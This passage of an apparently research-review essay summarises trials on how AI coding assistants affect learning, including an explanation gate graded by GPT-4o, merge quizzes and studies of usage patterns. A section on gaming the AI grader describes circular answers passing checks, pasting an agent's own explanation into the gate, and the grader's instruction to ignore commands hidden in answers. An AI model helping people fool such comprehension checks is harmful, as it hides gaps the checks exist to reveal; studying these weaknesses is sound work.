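The best evidence from professionals is less alarming for work they already know well. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) with practicing patent lawyers. The experiment varied whether the lawyers had access to AI, not how the assistant was designed. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or poorly than juniors in the control group. Autor and colleagues suggest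 that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. Senior lawyers may know enough to learn from a draft while correcting it. If engineers are similar, the 17% loss among pupils is a poor forecast for a staff engineer reviewing code in a language she has used for a decade. However, drafting patents with an assistant differs from handing a whole task to an agent and reading the result.

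Engineers also have less reason than the Turkish pupils to accept hints. The pupils knew that an exam would follow within the hour and count toward their grades, and many of those with GPT Base still asked for answers. An engineer has no exam to prepare for and usually has a deadline to meet.

The trials also measured whether people could produce a solution, while an engineer who supervises agents has to notice when somebody else's solution is wrong. The closest case is the pupils who passed on arithmetic errors even though they apparently had the skill to catch them. A mode that only withholds answers doesn't address this problem, because people practice solving problems but not distrusting a finished answer.

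These trials provide even less evidence about skill atrophy, because none followed experts long enough to compare how well they retained an established skill under different assistant designs.

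## A randomized trial of explaining code before accepting it

An explanation gate requires users to explain code after the assistant has written it and before they accept it. The best evidence for it comes from *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026), in which 78 novices built a web application and then repaired it without AI.

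The participants were 53 undergraduates in computer science or related subjects and 25 people who had recently finished a coding bootcamp. All could write a loop and a function in JavaScript, but none had professional experience with React, the JavaScript library the task required. Sankaranarayanan randomly assigned 26 people to each of three groups. The manual group had React's official documentation and no generative AI. The unrestricted group worked in the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model) in a side panel, and could merge the model's code by clicking Apply. The gated group had the same editor and model plus VibeCheck, an extension Sankaranarayanan developed for the study.

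### How the gate worked

1. VibeCheck watched for code that arrived in bulk. If two or more lines, or at least 50 characters, appeared at once, it assumed that the AI had written them.
2. It blocked the change and opened a window over the editor. The window asked the user to explain the code's causal logic and how it handled state updates. (State is the data an application currently holds, such as the list of courses a student has chosen.)
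3. It sent the answer to a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which graded it from 1 to 5. Sankaranarayanan chose a model from a different company because models can favor writing in their own style.
4. A score of 3 or more unlocked the code. After a lower score, the user saw two or three guiding questions and had to try again.

Users couldn't get around the window by editing the file directly, because VibeCheck reversed those edits too.

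Answers earn higher scores for explaining cause and effect. An answer that restates the code scores 1, and one that picks out a single relevant part scores 2. A score of 3 requires explaining how the parts work together, and the top scores also require some thought about what could go wrong.

The paper's sample answers are about code that enrolls a student in a course. One answer, which scores 2 and fails, says that a function sends the course's ID to the database and then changes the page. Another, which scores 3 and passes, says that the keyword `await` makes the application wait for the database to confirm the enrollment before updating its own list, so that the page and the database agree. Both answers are accurate, but only the second explains why the code has to wait.

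Participants in the gated group saw the window 172 times, an average of 6.6 times each. They needed 2.4 attempts on average to get past it, so the first explanation usually failed.

### Building the application, then repairing it

Participants had up to 90 minutes to build a course scheduler that let students log in, browse courses, enroll and see warnings about clashing times. Twelve automated checks scored the result. Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and planted a bug in the enrollment code, which participants had 30 minutes to find and fix by hand. In simplified form, the working code was:

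```js
const res = await fetch('/enroll');
if (res.ok) { updateUI(); } else { rollback(); }
```

The planted version removed the wait and the rollback, the step that undoes the change if enrollment fails:

```js
const res = fetch('/enroll');
updateUI();
```

With this bug, the page shows the student as enrolled even if the database never recorded the enrollment, in which case the course disappears when the student refreshes the page.

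*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reviewed a catalogue of 95 experiments on code comprehension and found none that tested participants on code they had produced themselves.

| Group | Average build score (of 100) | Average build time | Repaired the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 65.2 | 88.4 minutes | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| Unrestricted AI | 92.4 | 48.2 minutes | 6 of 26 (23%) |
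| AI with gate | 89.1 | 64.6 minutes | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The build scores of the two AI groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount. In the repair task, however, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the gated group. The gate took a median of 14.2 minutes, but the gated group still finished building well before the manual group.

The manual group's repair rate is harder to interpret because some participants in that group may have been repairing a less complete program. The automated checks had confirmed that everyone in the two AI groups started with working enrollment code, but the paper doesn't report this for the manual group. On one of the paper's measures, the manual group had met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out.

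### The size of the effect

With 26 people in a group, a few different outcomes would change the percentages a lot. A rough 95% interval for the gap between the gated and unrestricted groups is simple to work out from the counts. This is arithmetic and does not appear in the paper:

- Gap: 16/26 − 6/26 = 0.385
- Standard error: √(0.615 × 0.385 / 26 + 0.231 × 0.769 / 26) ≈ 0.126
- Interval: 0.385 ± 1.96 × 0.126, or about 14 to 63 percentage points

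The gate very probably helped people with this repair, but the benefit could be modest or very large. The same calculation gives an interval of −18 to 33 points for the manual group's lead over the gated group, so the trial can't show that explaining AI-written code is as good as writing the code oneself. The paper's overall chi-square for the three groups is 13.8, but its counts give 12.7. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

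Sankaranarayanan also calculates each group's comprehension debt by subtracting its repair rate from its build score. The debt is 92.4 − 23.1 = 69.3 points for the unrestricted group, 27.6 for the gated group and −4.0 for the manual group. These numbers look more precise than they are, and the repair counts are more informative. The build score is the share of checks that a group's applications passed, while the repair rate is the share of people who fixed one particular bug. A harder bug would have raised every group's debt even if participants understood their code just as well.

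### Why explaining might help

The gate's design relies on the self-explanation effect, the finding that people learn material better when they explain it to themselves. According to the research summary in *ExplainRoute* (2026), a paper on programming tutors, learners who write or speak their own explanations draw more inferences, connect new information to what they know and correct more of their misconceptions. The benefit comes from putting the explanation into words, and reading a correct one doesn't have the same effect.

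Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) gives estimates from a meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues. Across 36 studies that used open questions, as VibeCheck does, prompting people to explain improved learning by 0.56 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of a group to its 71st percentile. The estimate was 0.36 standard deviations when people explained worked examples, which are probably the closest match to finished code from an assistant.

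Careful reading may be less irritating than explaining code, but it may not provide the same benefit. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who used a coding agent with people who used a chatbot. Agent users who reviewed the changes to each file understood their code better than those who accepted edits automatically, but less well than the average chatbot user. Users chose how carefully to review, so self-selection may explain part of the difference among agent users.

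Explaining also takes time, and time spent on the material could account for some of the learning. *Can prompts improve self-explaining an online video lecture?* reports that prompts designed to draw out explanations did so, but that the type of prompt also affected how long people spent learning. The gate trial has the same problem, because its gated group spent 36.3 minutes writing code by hand, trying to understand code or answering the gate, while the unrestricted group spent 18.5 minutes on such work. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the interruption itself may have helped, regardless of what people had to write.

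A fourth group that had to reread each block for two minutes before accepting it would have helped separate the two explanations. *No Causal Self‐Explanation Effect for Factual Knowledge* (2026) compared self-explanation with rereading in 208 people who learned invented facts, and found no benefit from explaining. Invented facts have little causal logic to work out, so this result may not carry over to code, but it is a reason to include a rereading group in future gate trials.

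### The gate's question and the planted bug

The gate's question was always about how the code handled state updates, and the planted bug was a fault in a state update. The sample answer that scores 3 mentions the keyword `await`, and the one that scores 5 describes the rollback. The bug removed both. People in the gated group had therefore practiced explaining the mechanism that the bug later broke.

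In the gated group, 72% at first described the gate as annoying or an obstacle, but 64% of those who fixed the bug said it was the only reason they knew where to look. This is good evidence that the question worked for this bug. It doesn't show whether the same people would have found a fault in code that has much less to do with waiting for a database, such as the code that detects clashing course times.

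The repair task also began immediately after the building phase, so participants had explained the enrollment code within the previous hour or so. An engineer fixing a failed service may not have looked at its code for months. Sankaranarayanan lists retention over months as a question for future work.

It is also unclear how well the results apply to experienced engineers. The paper suggests the gate might be pure overhead for experts, because they already have a good mental model of what the code does. An expert who knows `await` well may gain nothing from explaining it again. But she could still benefit from a question about a part of the system she has never seen, so a gate with questions tailored to each person's knowledge might be worth her time. The paper proposes something similar, with requirements that relax as the user becomes more competent.

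People may be able to do some of this without a gate. In the unrestricted group, the six members who fixed the bug had asked Claude for explanations an average of 4.2 times, compared with 0.4 for the twenty who failed. But the six chose to ask, so they may simply have been more curious or capable programmers.

### Gaming an AI grader

Of the answers GPT-4o rejected, 62% were circular, repeating the prompt or variable names without explaining what caused what. The paper cites one participant, P-55, as an example of gaming the system. P-55 relied on circular explanations, still finished with a build score of 82, and then failed the repair.

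The grading is hard to check. An expert in learning design helped calibrate the scale, but to protect privacy VibeCheck recorded only the length and score of each answer, so human experts can't grade the same answers from the logs and compare. Even the caption for the paper's example of a good explanation places that example at level 3 but also gives it 5 out of 5.

The gate would be easier to game at work than in the trial, where participants were observed and had no deadline beyond the session. A developer could ask the agent that wrote the code to explain it, then paste the explanation into the window. GPT-4o had instructions to ignore commands hidden in an answer, but it couldn't detect copied answers. Passing the gate this way would show only that the agent can explain its own code.

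A longer conversation is probably harder to fake than a single paragraph. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI system that examines students on their own programs in a 16-minute dialogue, without a human examiner. Its scores were unrelated to the quality of the submitted code but correlated with students' performance across their degree. This suggests that the system measured something about the students that their code didn't reveal. The system has not yet been compared with human examiners. A team could use such an examination occasionally, but sixteen minutes is too long for every change.

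### Understanding this code and writing new code

The gate trial tested participants' understanding of particular code, which is what comprehension debt concerns. It did not test hands-on skill, which also has to work on new problems. Someone could explain the enrollment function and restore two missing pieces of it, yet be unable to write it from an empty file. The trial neither tested participants' unassisted skill beforehand nor gave them a new problem afterward, so it did not measure K1 − K0 in Fan's notation.

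An earlier study came closer to testing the skill of writing code. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared seven ways of making students engage with code from an AI, including the lead-and-reveal method. Another, called Explain-before-Usage, showed students the finished code and required them to answer three to five short questions about parts of it before using it. A model scored each answer from 0 to 5. Students had three attempts at each question and then saw the correct answer, so they could all eventually use the code.

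The first experiment divided 82 students into eight groups of 10 or 11. After four practice tasks with AI, they wrote two programs without it, each very similar to one they had practiced. The group with plain AI scored 31.5 on average and the lead-and-reveal group scored 58.3, but none of the seven methods beat plain AI by a statistically significant margin. Explain-before-Usage was not among the three methods the researchers judged most effective. One student who used it complained that the questions covered small pieces of the code and didn't help with the whole.

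The groups were so small that a useful effect could easily have gone undetected. Kazemitabaar and colleagues calculated that they would have needed about 153 students.

In a second experiment, 42 students each tried plain AI and two improved methods. One of these methods combined explanation questions with an exercise in predicting the values of variables. When students later filled in missing lines of related code without AI, they scored 64.3 after the combined method and 57.6 after plain AI. That difference could also be due to chance, and the combined method took 2.66 times as long.

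These results don't contradict the gate trial, because the tests were different. Sankaranarayanan's participants repaired a program they had just explained, while Kazemitabaar's students wrote code for a related problem. If explaining mainly helps people remember the code in front of them, it would help more with repairing that code than with writing a new program. An engineer could then pass a gate every day and know her team's training pipeline well, but still struggle to write a data loader by herself.

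So far, the large effect comes from a single study by the person who designed the gate. Sankaranarayanan has released VibeCheck, the task, the planted bug and the scoring software, so another team could repeat the experiment with a delay of a month and add a second task in which everyone writes something new.

### Quizzes before a merge

VibeCheck reacts to every block of code, which suits a chat panel that produces one block at a time. A coding agent may change twenty files before anyone looks at them. Several independent developers have built tools that wait until the end. They quiz people on a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a team reviews before merging it into the shared code. (Some teams and open-source projects instead make contributors explain their changes to another person.)

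PR Quiz is one example. According to dkamm, in *PR Quiz*, the tool works as follows:

- It starts when a reviewer approves a pull request, so it tests the person who checked the agent's code.
- By default, it ignores pull requests with fewer than 100 changed lines and leaves out files that other software generates automatically.
- An OpenAI model writes multiple-choice questions about the rest.
- The reviewer has ten minutes and three attempts to pass, and the team can block the merge until they do.

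The team can change all of these limits, and can even allow unlimited attempts.

*I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code* describes a similar tool, Commit Comprehension Gate, which sends the changes to Claude and generates multiple-choice questions before it allows a merge. Its developer argues that automated tests catch code that stops working, but nothing checks whether the developer understood the change. sphinx-ci creates a quiz when somebody types a command in the pull request's comments. One of its sample questions asks what happens to existing users when a change lowers the default number of retries from 3 to 0. This is a good question for a reviewer because the consequence is easy to miss when reading the changed line.

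These tools have less support than VibeCheck. The gate trial used open questions, whereas a multiple-choice question shows the developer the correct answer to recognize. In figures from Clearing House Unterricht, multiple-choice prompts had an estimated effect of 0.24 standard deviations, less than half the estimate for open questions. The multiple-choice estimate came from only two studies and was not statistically significant. In *Show HN*, the post that launched PR Quiz, Dkamm reports limited testing of which models write better questions, but not of what developers learn from them.

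A merge quiz could still check whether anyone has read the code, provided that people can't answer the questions from general programming knowledge and don't hand the quiz to another AI. Its makers could test the questions by giving them to developers who have seen the changes and developers who haven't.

Examen addresses a different problem, which is that developers can be confident and wrong about their own code. It quizzes them on their repository and asks them to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5 before they see whether it is correct. The results page highlights the wrong answers they were confident in. Examen runs on the developer's own computer and doesn't block merges, so the people who most need it can choose not to use it.

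## Experiments in which people chose how to use the assistant

Engineers who want to keep learning are often advised to ask an assistant for explanations and delegate less. That advice comes mostly from experiments in which participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and those with AI chose how to use it. These experiments can show the average effect of access to AI, but they are much weaker evidence about which way of using it is best, because participants chose their own.

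### Learning an unfamiliar Python library

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 developers who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programs. Such a program starts several jobs and works on one while another waits. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although InfoQ (2026) described them as junior engineers.

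Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and fetching records while handling missing ones. Half had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution to either task. The other half worked without AI. Then, without AI, all participants took a 14-question quiz on concepts, code reading and debugging.

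An invented example shows how someone could finish the first task without learning much about the library:

```python
async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
    nursery.start_soon(timer)
    nursery.start_soon(download)
```

This code runs the timer and a download at the same time. If the download crashes, Trio also cancels the timer. A developer who pastes the code and sees the seconds appear has no reason to find that out, but one whose timer keeps stopping probably will.

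The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17% difference, although it is about 15% of the available points. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, which would put a typical AI user at about the 23rd percentile of the group without AI. The groups differed most on the debugging questions. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think helped them learn.

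The AI group did not finish significantly faster. Some people in it spent up to 11 minutes in total composing questions. The study's design also partly explains the lack of a speedup. In a pilot with 20 people, AI users were significantly faster because the others struggled with ordinary Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints to the main study. Even with the hints, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, which everyone with AI completed.

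Companies that run their own tests may need to check that people in the no-AI group don't use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, about 35% of that group used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check using screen recordings.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. The times and scores are averages.

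| Pattern | What people did | People | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts, wrote the code and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
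| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Started with a question or two, then delegated everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who scored well in the study either wrote the code themselves or followed up on what the AI had written. The Decoder summarized the study in a headline as showing that AI coding tools hurt learning unless users ask why. That doesn't quite match the data, since 21 of the 25 AI users with recordings asked for an explanation at some point.

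The best score comes from two people who worked almost exactly like the four who delegated, but asked questions afterward. One unusually able programmer could account for much of the difference in scores.

Developers who used the three high-scoring patterns also learned little or no more than the average developer without AI, and took roughly the same time. Weighted by the number of people, those three patterns average about 69%, and all six average about 51%. The group without AI scored 15 to 17 points more than the AI group, so its average was probably around 67%.

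### Self-selection in numbers

Yao points out that participants chose these patterns themselves, so the split between them is only descriptive. A small invented example shows how misleading such a split can be.

Suppose 100 developers learn a library with an assistant. Fifty of them are curious or already know related material, and would score 75 on a quiz however they used it. The other fifty would score 45. Asking for explanations has no effect on anybody's score, but the stronger developers are more inclined to do it:

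| | Stronger developers (score 75) | Weaker developers (score 45) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for explanations | 40 | 10 | (40 × 75 + 10 × 45) / 50 = 69 |
| Delegated | 10 | 40 | (10 × 75 + 40 × 45) / 50 = 51 |

The people who asked questions score 18 points higher, even though asking had no effect on their scores. If their manager told the people who delegated to ask for explanations too, the delegating group's average would stay at 51.

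Now suppose asking does help, adding 5 points to anyone's score. The askers' average rises to 74, so the gap grows to 23 points. Telling the delegators to ask would raise their average from 51 to 56. The habit is worth having, but anyone who took the whole gap as its effect would overestimate it more than fourfold.

Understanding can also affect how people use the assistant. Confused people have more reason to paste in one error after another, so confusion may be as much a cause of the iterative debugging pattern as a result of it. Testing participants' knowledge beforehand would help separate these explanations, but it wouldn't measure differences in curiosity or patience.

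Comparing the high-scoring AI patterns with the group that had no AI is also unfair. That group's average includes people who would have delegated everything if they'd had the chance, while the high-scoring patterns exclude such people.

### Finding planted errors in one's own code

One way to control for differences between people is to compare each person with themselves. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, by Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, did this with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The researchers varied which program went with which condition. Participants read each task before learning whether they could use the assistant, so that nobody would read less carefully in expectation of help.

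Participants didn't know they would be tested on their understanding. Once their programs worked, the experimenter planted four errors in each, such as a count that was off by one or a reversed condition. For the third program, the researchers supplied a finished solution, taken from a code library or generated by a language model, and planted five errors in it. Participants then had to find the errors by reading the code, without AI or other tools.

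| Code | Errors found | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the assistant | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People spent about 20% less time on their own code than on generated code and found about 11% more errors in their own. Adjusted for experience and other factors, the difference in time per error was 21.7%, but it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

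The assistant saved people about ten minutes while they were writing the programs, which took 14 and a half minutes on average with AI and nearly 25 minutes without it. That outweighs the thirty seconds lost afterward, if the extra missed errors are acceptable. However, these programs were single methods that participants had finished within the same session. An engineer who inherits months of generated code would have more to understand and would remember less of it.

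Memory probably explains part of the result. Of the errors participants found in their own code, they said they had spotted 59% because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in generated code. The test therefore measures familiarity with the particular program as well as the ability to find faults, and a lack of familiarity is closer to comprehension debt than to a loss of hands-on skill.

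The researchers also measured how much of each participant's finished program came from the model's answers, and how much of the task description the participant had copied into prompts. People who scored high on both took the longest to find errors. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and self-selection is again a problem, since people who paste in a whole assignment and accept the result may differ from those who write their own prompts.

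### What developers said about generated code

All 33 participants who were interviewed agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own, and nine said it feels more like unfamiliar code. Yet when they rated how well they understood the programs from the experiment, 18 gave the generated code and their own the same rating. Screen recordings showed no obvious sign that they checked generated code more thoroughly, and ten admitted checking it only superficially. One stopped checking once the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self".

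Five participants thought that their own mistakes while writing the code had shown them where to look for errors. This fits how Shen and Tamkin explain the gap in debugging scores. An explanation from the assistant can't easily replace that experience, because a correct explanation rarely includes the mistakes a particular reader would have made.

Participants described several ways of coping:

- Eleven were more comfortable delegating work that was simple, easy to check or not critical.
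- Seven avoided AI for coding when learning something new or working on hobby projects.
- Seven asked for smaller pieces of code at a time.
- Six spent extra time studying the generated solution.
- Six asked the model to help them understand code.

The experiment didn't test any of these habits. Some are easier to apply than others, because an engineer can decide to request one function at a time but may not know in advance which task will be critical.

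### Memory after 48 hours

Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested whether people who use AI forget faster. The analysis covers 55 computer science students who were taking or had just finished their first programming course. The students completed three short C programs using either ChatGPT or web search. They then answered ten open questions about the programs and the underlying concepts without seeing their code, and answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

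| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Programming score | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterward | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

The gap in recall was 12 points at first and 13 points two days later, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they forgot. The ChatGPT users seem to have learned less during the task but retained what they learned about as well as the other group. A review session two days later might therefore not help an engineer who never understood the code, unless it teaches the material again.

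The repeated questions may have hidden some forgetting, because recalling an answer helps people remember it. The students also knew that a follow-up was coming. They wrote no new code without help, so the study measured memory of finished programs and related concepts, which is only part of unassisted performance.

### An experiment in which AI access raised scores

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that undergraduates who were free to use AI scored higher than those who weren't. In the experiment, 211 students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. About half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and roughly 70% of those did. All the students then took a test without AI, and returned about a week later for another test and another essay, also without AI.

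Students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later they were still ahead by 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, and graders also rated their new essays higher. The results from the second week are less certain, because the test difference had a p-value of 0.068, above the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Cheating may have inflated the first result. Students in the AI group were more likely to admit breaking the rules on that test, and leaving out those who admitted it reduces the effect to 0.15 standard deviations. The researchers found no cheating in the second session, so it can't explain the later gain in the same way.

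Several differences between this experiment and Shen and Tamkin's could explain the opposite results. The students had a fixed period in a quiet lab with little else to do. Those with access to AI worked as long as those without it, but spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Correct test answers earned the students tickets for a cash lottery, whereas Shen and Tamkin paid their participants a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as possible.

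The tests also differed. An assistant that explains gene editing well gives students much of what they need to answer questions about it, but diagnosing a broken program takes practice, and reading provides little of that. The two studies differ in so many ways that nobody can say which difference matters most.

An engineer's working day usually looks more like Shen and Tamkin's setup. If an agent saves two hours on a ticket, the engineer tends to spend them on the next ticket. A team that set aside some of that time for reading the code or its documentation would be closer to the conditions in which AI access helped.

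Other experiments have also found a benefit on average. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 in which students used AI to learn and then took tests without it, and the average gain was 0.19 standard deviations. The experiments covered subjects from mathematics to medicine, and some used purpose-built tutors. The results are a reason to doubt that AI inevitably harms learning, but they don't disprove the losses that researchers have found in programming.

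Contractor and Reyes also sorted the AI users by what they did. Most worked with the AI, mainly by asking for explanations, and a week later they scored 0.24 standard deviations above the group without access. The 9% who had the AI do the work scored 0.24 below that group. That 9% is about half a dozen students, so their result could easily be due to chance and is weak support for the usual advice. Self-selection applies here too, and Contractor and Reyes call the comparison descriptive.

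### Making help cheaper or more expensive

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) influenced how much help people chose to request by changing its price. In their experiment, 124 adults solved puzzles in which they used logical clues to put six objects in the right order. They worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes with help available to some of them, and finally alone again. The help came from a simulated AI that was always right. Each request revealed the position of one object and cost either 0.1 or 0.18 points. A solved puzzle earned one point, and points were worth money.

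The researchers randomly assigned the price, so the groups should have been similar at the start. People with cheap help requested it 6.7 times on average, twice as often as people with expensive help. From the first phase to the last, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help.

The groups fall in the order one would expect if easy help reduces learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference in requests and the difference in improvement between easy help and no help both had p-values just under 0.10, on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided one. All three groups were also about equally accurate in the last phase, though people who'd had easy help were slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for those who'd had none.

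The number of requests an individual made was a poor predictor of how much they learned. Wu and colleagues got better predictions from the share of time people spent working on a puzzle before asking for help. Two engineers who each consult an agent ten times a day could therefore learn different amounts if one asks immediately and the other first spends ten minutes on the problem. But people chose when to ask, so this link is only an association. More able or determined people may wait longer before asking.

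A larger set of trials by Liu and colleagues (2026), with 1,222 participants in total, had similar results. According to Fan, assistance improved immediate performance but lowered later unassisted performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. Wu and colleagues add that people who'd had AI were also less persistent, on mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension tasks. The harm was concentrated among participants who had asked for solutions. Contractor and Reyes report that those who asked for hints scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than those who asked for answers. The large sample makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't remove self-selection from the comparison between hints and answers.

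### Does telling people to ask help?

The most useful experiments randomly assign advice on how to use the assistant. Contractor and Reyes found six that steered learners toward a particular way of using the same AI tool, including Bastani and colleagues' experiment in Turkey with a tutor that gave hints. In four of the six, this steering raised later test scores.

Only two of the six experiments tested written guidance, which is the closest match to a company telling its engineers how to use an agent. Gallegos (2026) found a gain of 0.22 standard deviations. Franco and colleagues (2026) found that guidance made students paste fewer questions into the AI but did not raise their exam scores. The second result fits the case in the invented example where a habit is mostly a sign of a good learner, and people who adopt it learn no more than before.

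Experiments that built the desired behavior into the task had more consistent results. A fixed sequence of prompts raised scores by 0.78 standard deviations in an experiment by Hou and colleagues (2026), and requiring participants to take notes raised them by 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations in one by Kreijkes and colleagues (2026). The 0.78 result is unusually large and should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

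### Habits that remain plausible

Trying the problem before asking for help is the habit with the best support. It fits the results of the puzzle study, the debugging scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, and what developers told Oertel and colleagues about their own mistakes.

Asking the assistant about concepts and then writing the code by hand is also promising when the material is new. It was the fastest of the high-scoring patterns in Shen and Tamkin's table, and seven people used it, more than any other pattern. But it gives up most of the benefit of a coding agent, so it makes more sense in the first week with a library than for routine changes later.

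Asking questions about code after the agent has written it would fit more easily into a normal day. The evidence from people who chose to do this is thin, since it comes from the two people with the highest quiz scores and the six in the explanation gate trial who asked for explanations and fixed the bug. The gate trial is better evidence because it randomly assigned people to explain their code, although explaining takes more effort than reading an answer.

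All of these experiments used chat assistants or a simulation. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with agents, which need fewer questions from the user. *(Im)Paired Programming* offers some support for this. As Oertel and colleagues summarize it, students who built a website with a coding agent remembered much less about their code than students who used a chatbot.

### A trial of the advice

To test the advice, a company could give all participants the same coding agent and tell a randomly chosen half to write down their own diagnosis before each request. Everyone would take a test without AI at the start and another a month later, with new faults in code they hadn't seen.

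Such a trial would need to be larger than Shen and Tamkin's. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a two-group trial needs about 15.7 / d² people in each group, where d is the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.74 requires about 29 people per group. In the invented example, asking raised a developer's score by 5 points, but half of the developers already did it, so advising everyone to ask would raise the average by only 2.5 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, d is 0.17 and each group needs about 565 people.

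Recruiting only people who usually delegate would make the trial much more practical. Each of them could gain the full 5 points, so d would be 0.33 and about 140 people per group would be enough if everyone followed the advice. Some wouldn't, which would shrink the measured effect. The researchers should still analyze them in their assigned group, because dropping them would mean comparing only the more diligent members of one group with everyone in the other.

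## Long-run records: what unassisted practice and testing preserve

An engineer who wants to keep a skill can reserve some work to do without an agent, such as fixing one bug a week. The evidence for this practice is indirect and comes mainly from researchers who followed competitive programmers, doctors and lawyers for months or years. They examined what people could do without AI after prolonged use, but none of them assigned anyone a schedule of practice without AI or studied engineers at their jobs.

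### Competitive programmers

From 2018 to 2025, Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practice and compete at solving programming puzzles. Contest results determine each user's rating, which, like a chess rating, measures skill relative to other users. Anyone can join, and nobody supervises the contests. Codeforces banned AI from its contests in September 2024, but doesn't enforce the rule.

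About a quarter of these users had also reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, or the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school pupils. Finalists in both contests have come through qualifying rounds and compete in person, under supervision and without AI.

Codeforces has no record of who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from three signs in people's practice:

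- They solve more problems on the first attempt.
- They need fewer attempts for each problem they solve.
- They resubmit less often within thirty minutes of a failure.

Someone working alone usually submits a program, learns that it failed, looks for the bug and tries again. Code from an AI often passes the first time. When it doesn't, a user who didn't write it may be unable to fix it quickly. Yao combined the three signs into one score. A high score suggests AI use. It also means the user went through fewer rounds of correcting mistakes, which is much of debugging practice.

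Among users who had not reached either final, those with a score one standard deviation higher after ChatGPT's release gained about 18 fewer rating points. This difference is small, since users gained 300 points on average over the period and an 18-point lead gives a player about a 53% chance of winning under the standard chess formula. The association was stronger among people who had started competing more recently. Each one-unit increase in the score was associated with a shortfall of about 4 points for people who started between 2015 and 2018, 11 for those who started between 2019 and mid-2021, and 23 for those who started after GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. The association disappeared among users whose rating had ever reached 1,800.

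Users who had reached one of the finals showed no clear association between AI-like practice and rating gains. Yao also examined how ICPC finalists' practice had changed since before ChatGPT. Among finalists who had started competing after Copilot's preview, those who shifted more toward AI-like practice tended to have higher team scores at the finals, where they had no AI. Each additional standard deviation of shift was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved than the pattern among the earliest entrants would predict, in a group that averaged 4.8.

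### How AI-like practice can go with both worse and better results

Yao explains the two results with a simple model in which skill comes only from a person's own effort. AI can make that effort more productive, but someone who makes no effort learns nothing however much AI they use. So two people with identical practice records can have very different skills.

An invented example shows how this could produce opposite associations. Suppose 100 users practice in the AI-like way and another 100 don't. Everyone in the second group gains 300 rating points. In the AI-like group, 70 people paste in the AI's solutions and gain 250, while 30 solve the problems themselves, use AI to check their reasoning and gain 350. The AI-like group's average gain is (70 × 250 + 30 × 350) / 100 = 280, 20 points less than the other group's.

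Now suppose a qualifying round without AI excludes the 70 who pasted solutions and admits everyone else. The remaining 30 AI-like users average 350, which is 50 points more than the others. The association has reversed, although the round didn't change anyone's habits or skill.

If Yao is right, the good ICPC results provide little evidence about whether banning AI helps people learn. They suggest that some people who practice with AI still become very good at programming without it, and that a supervised contest is one way to identify them.

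### Weak points in the Codeforces evidence

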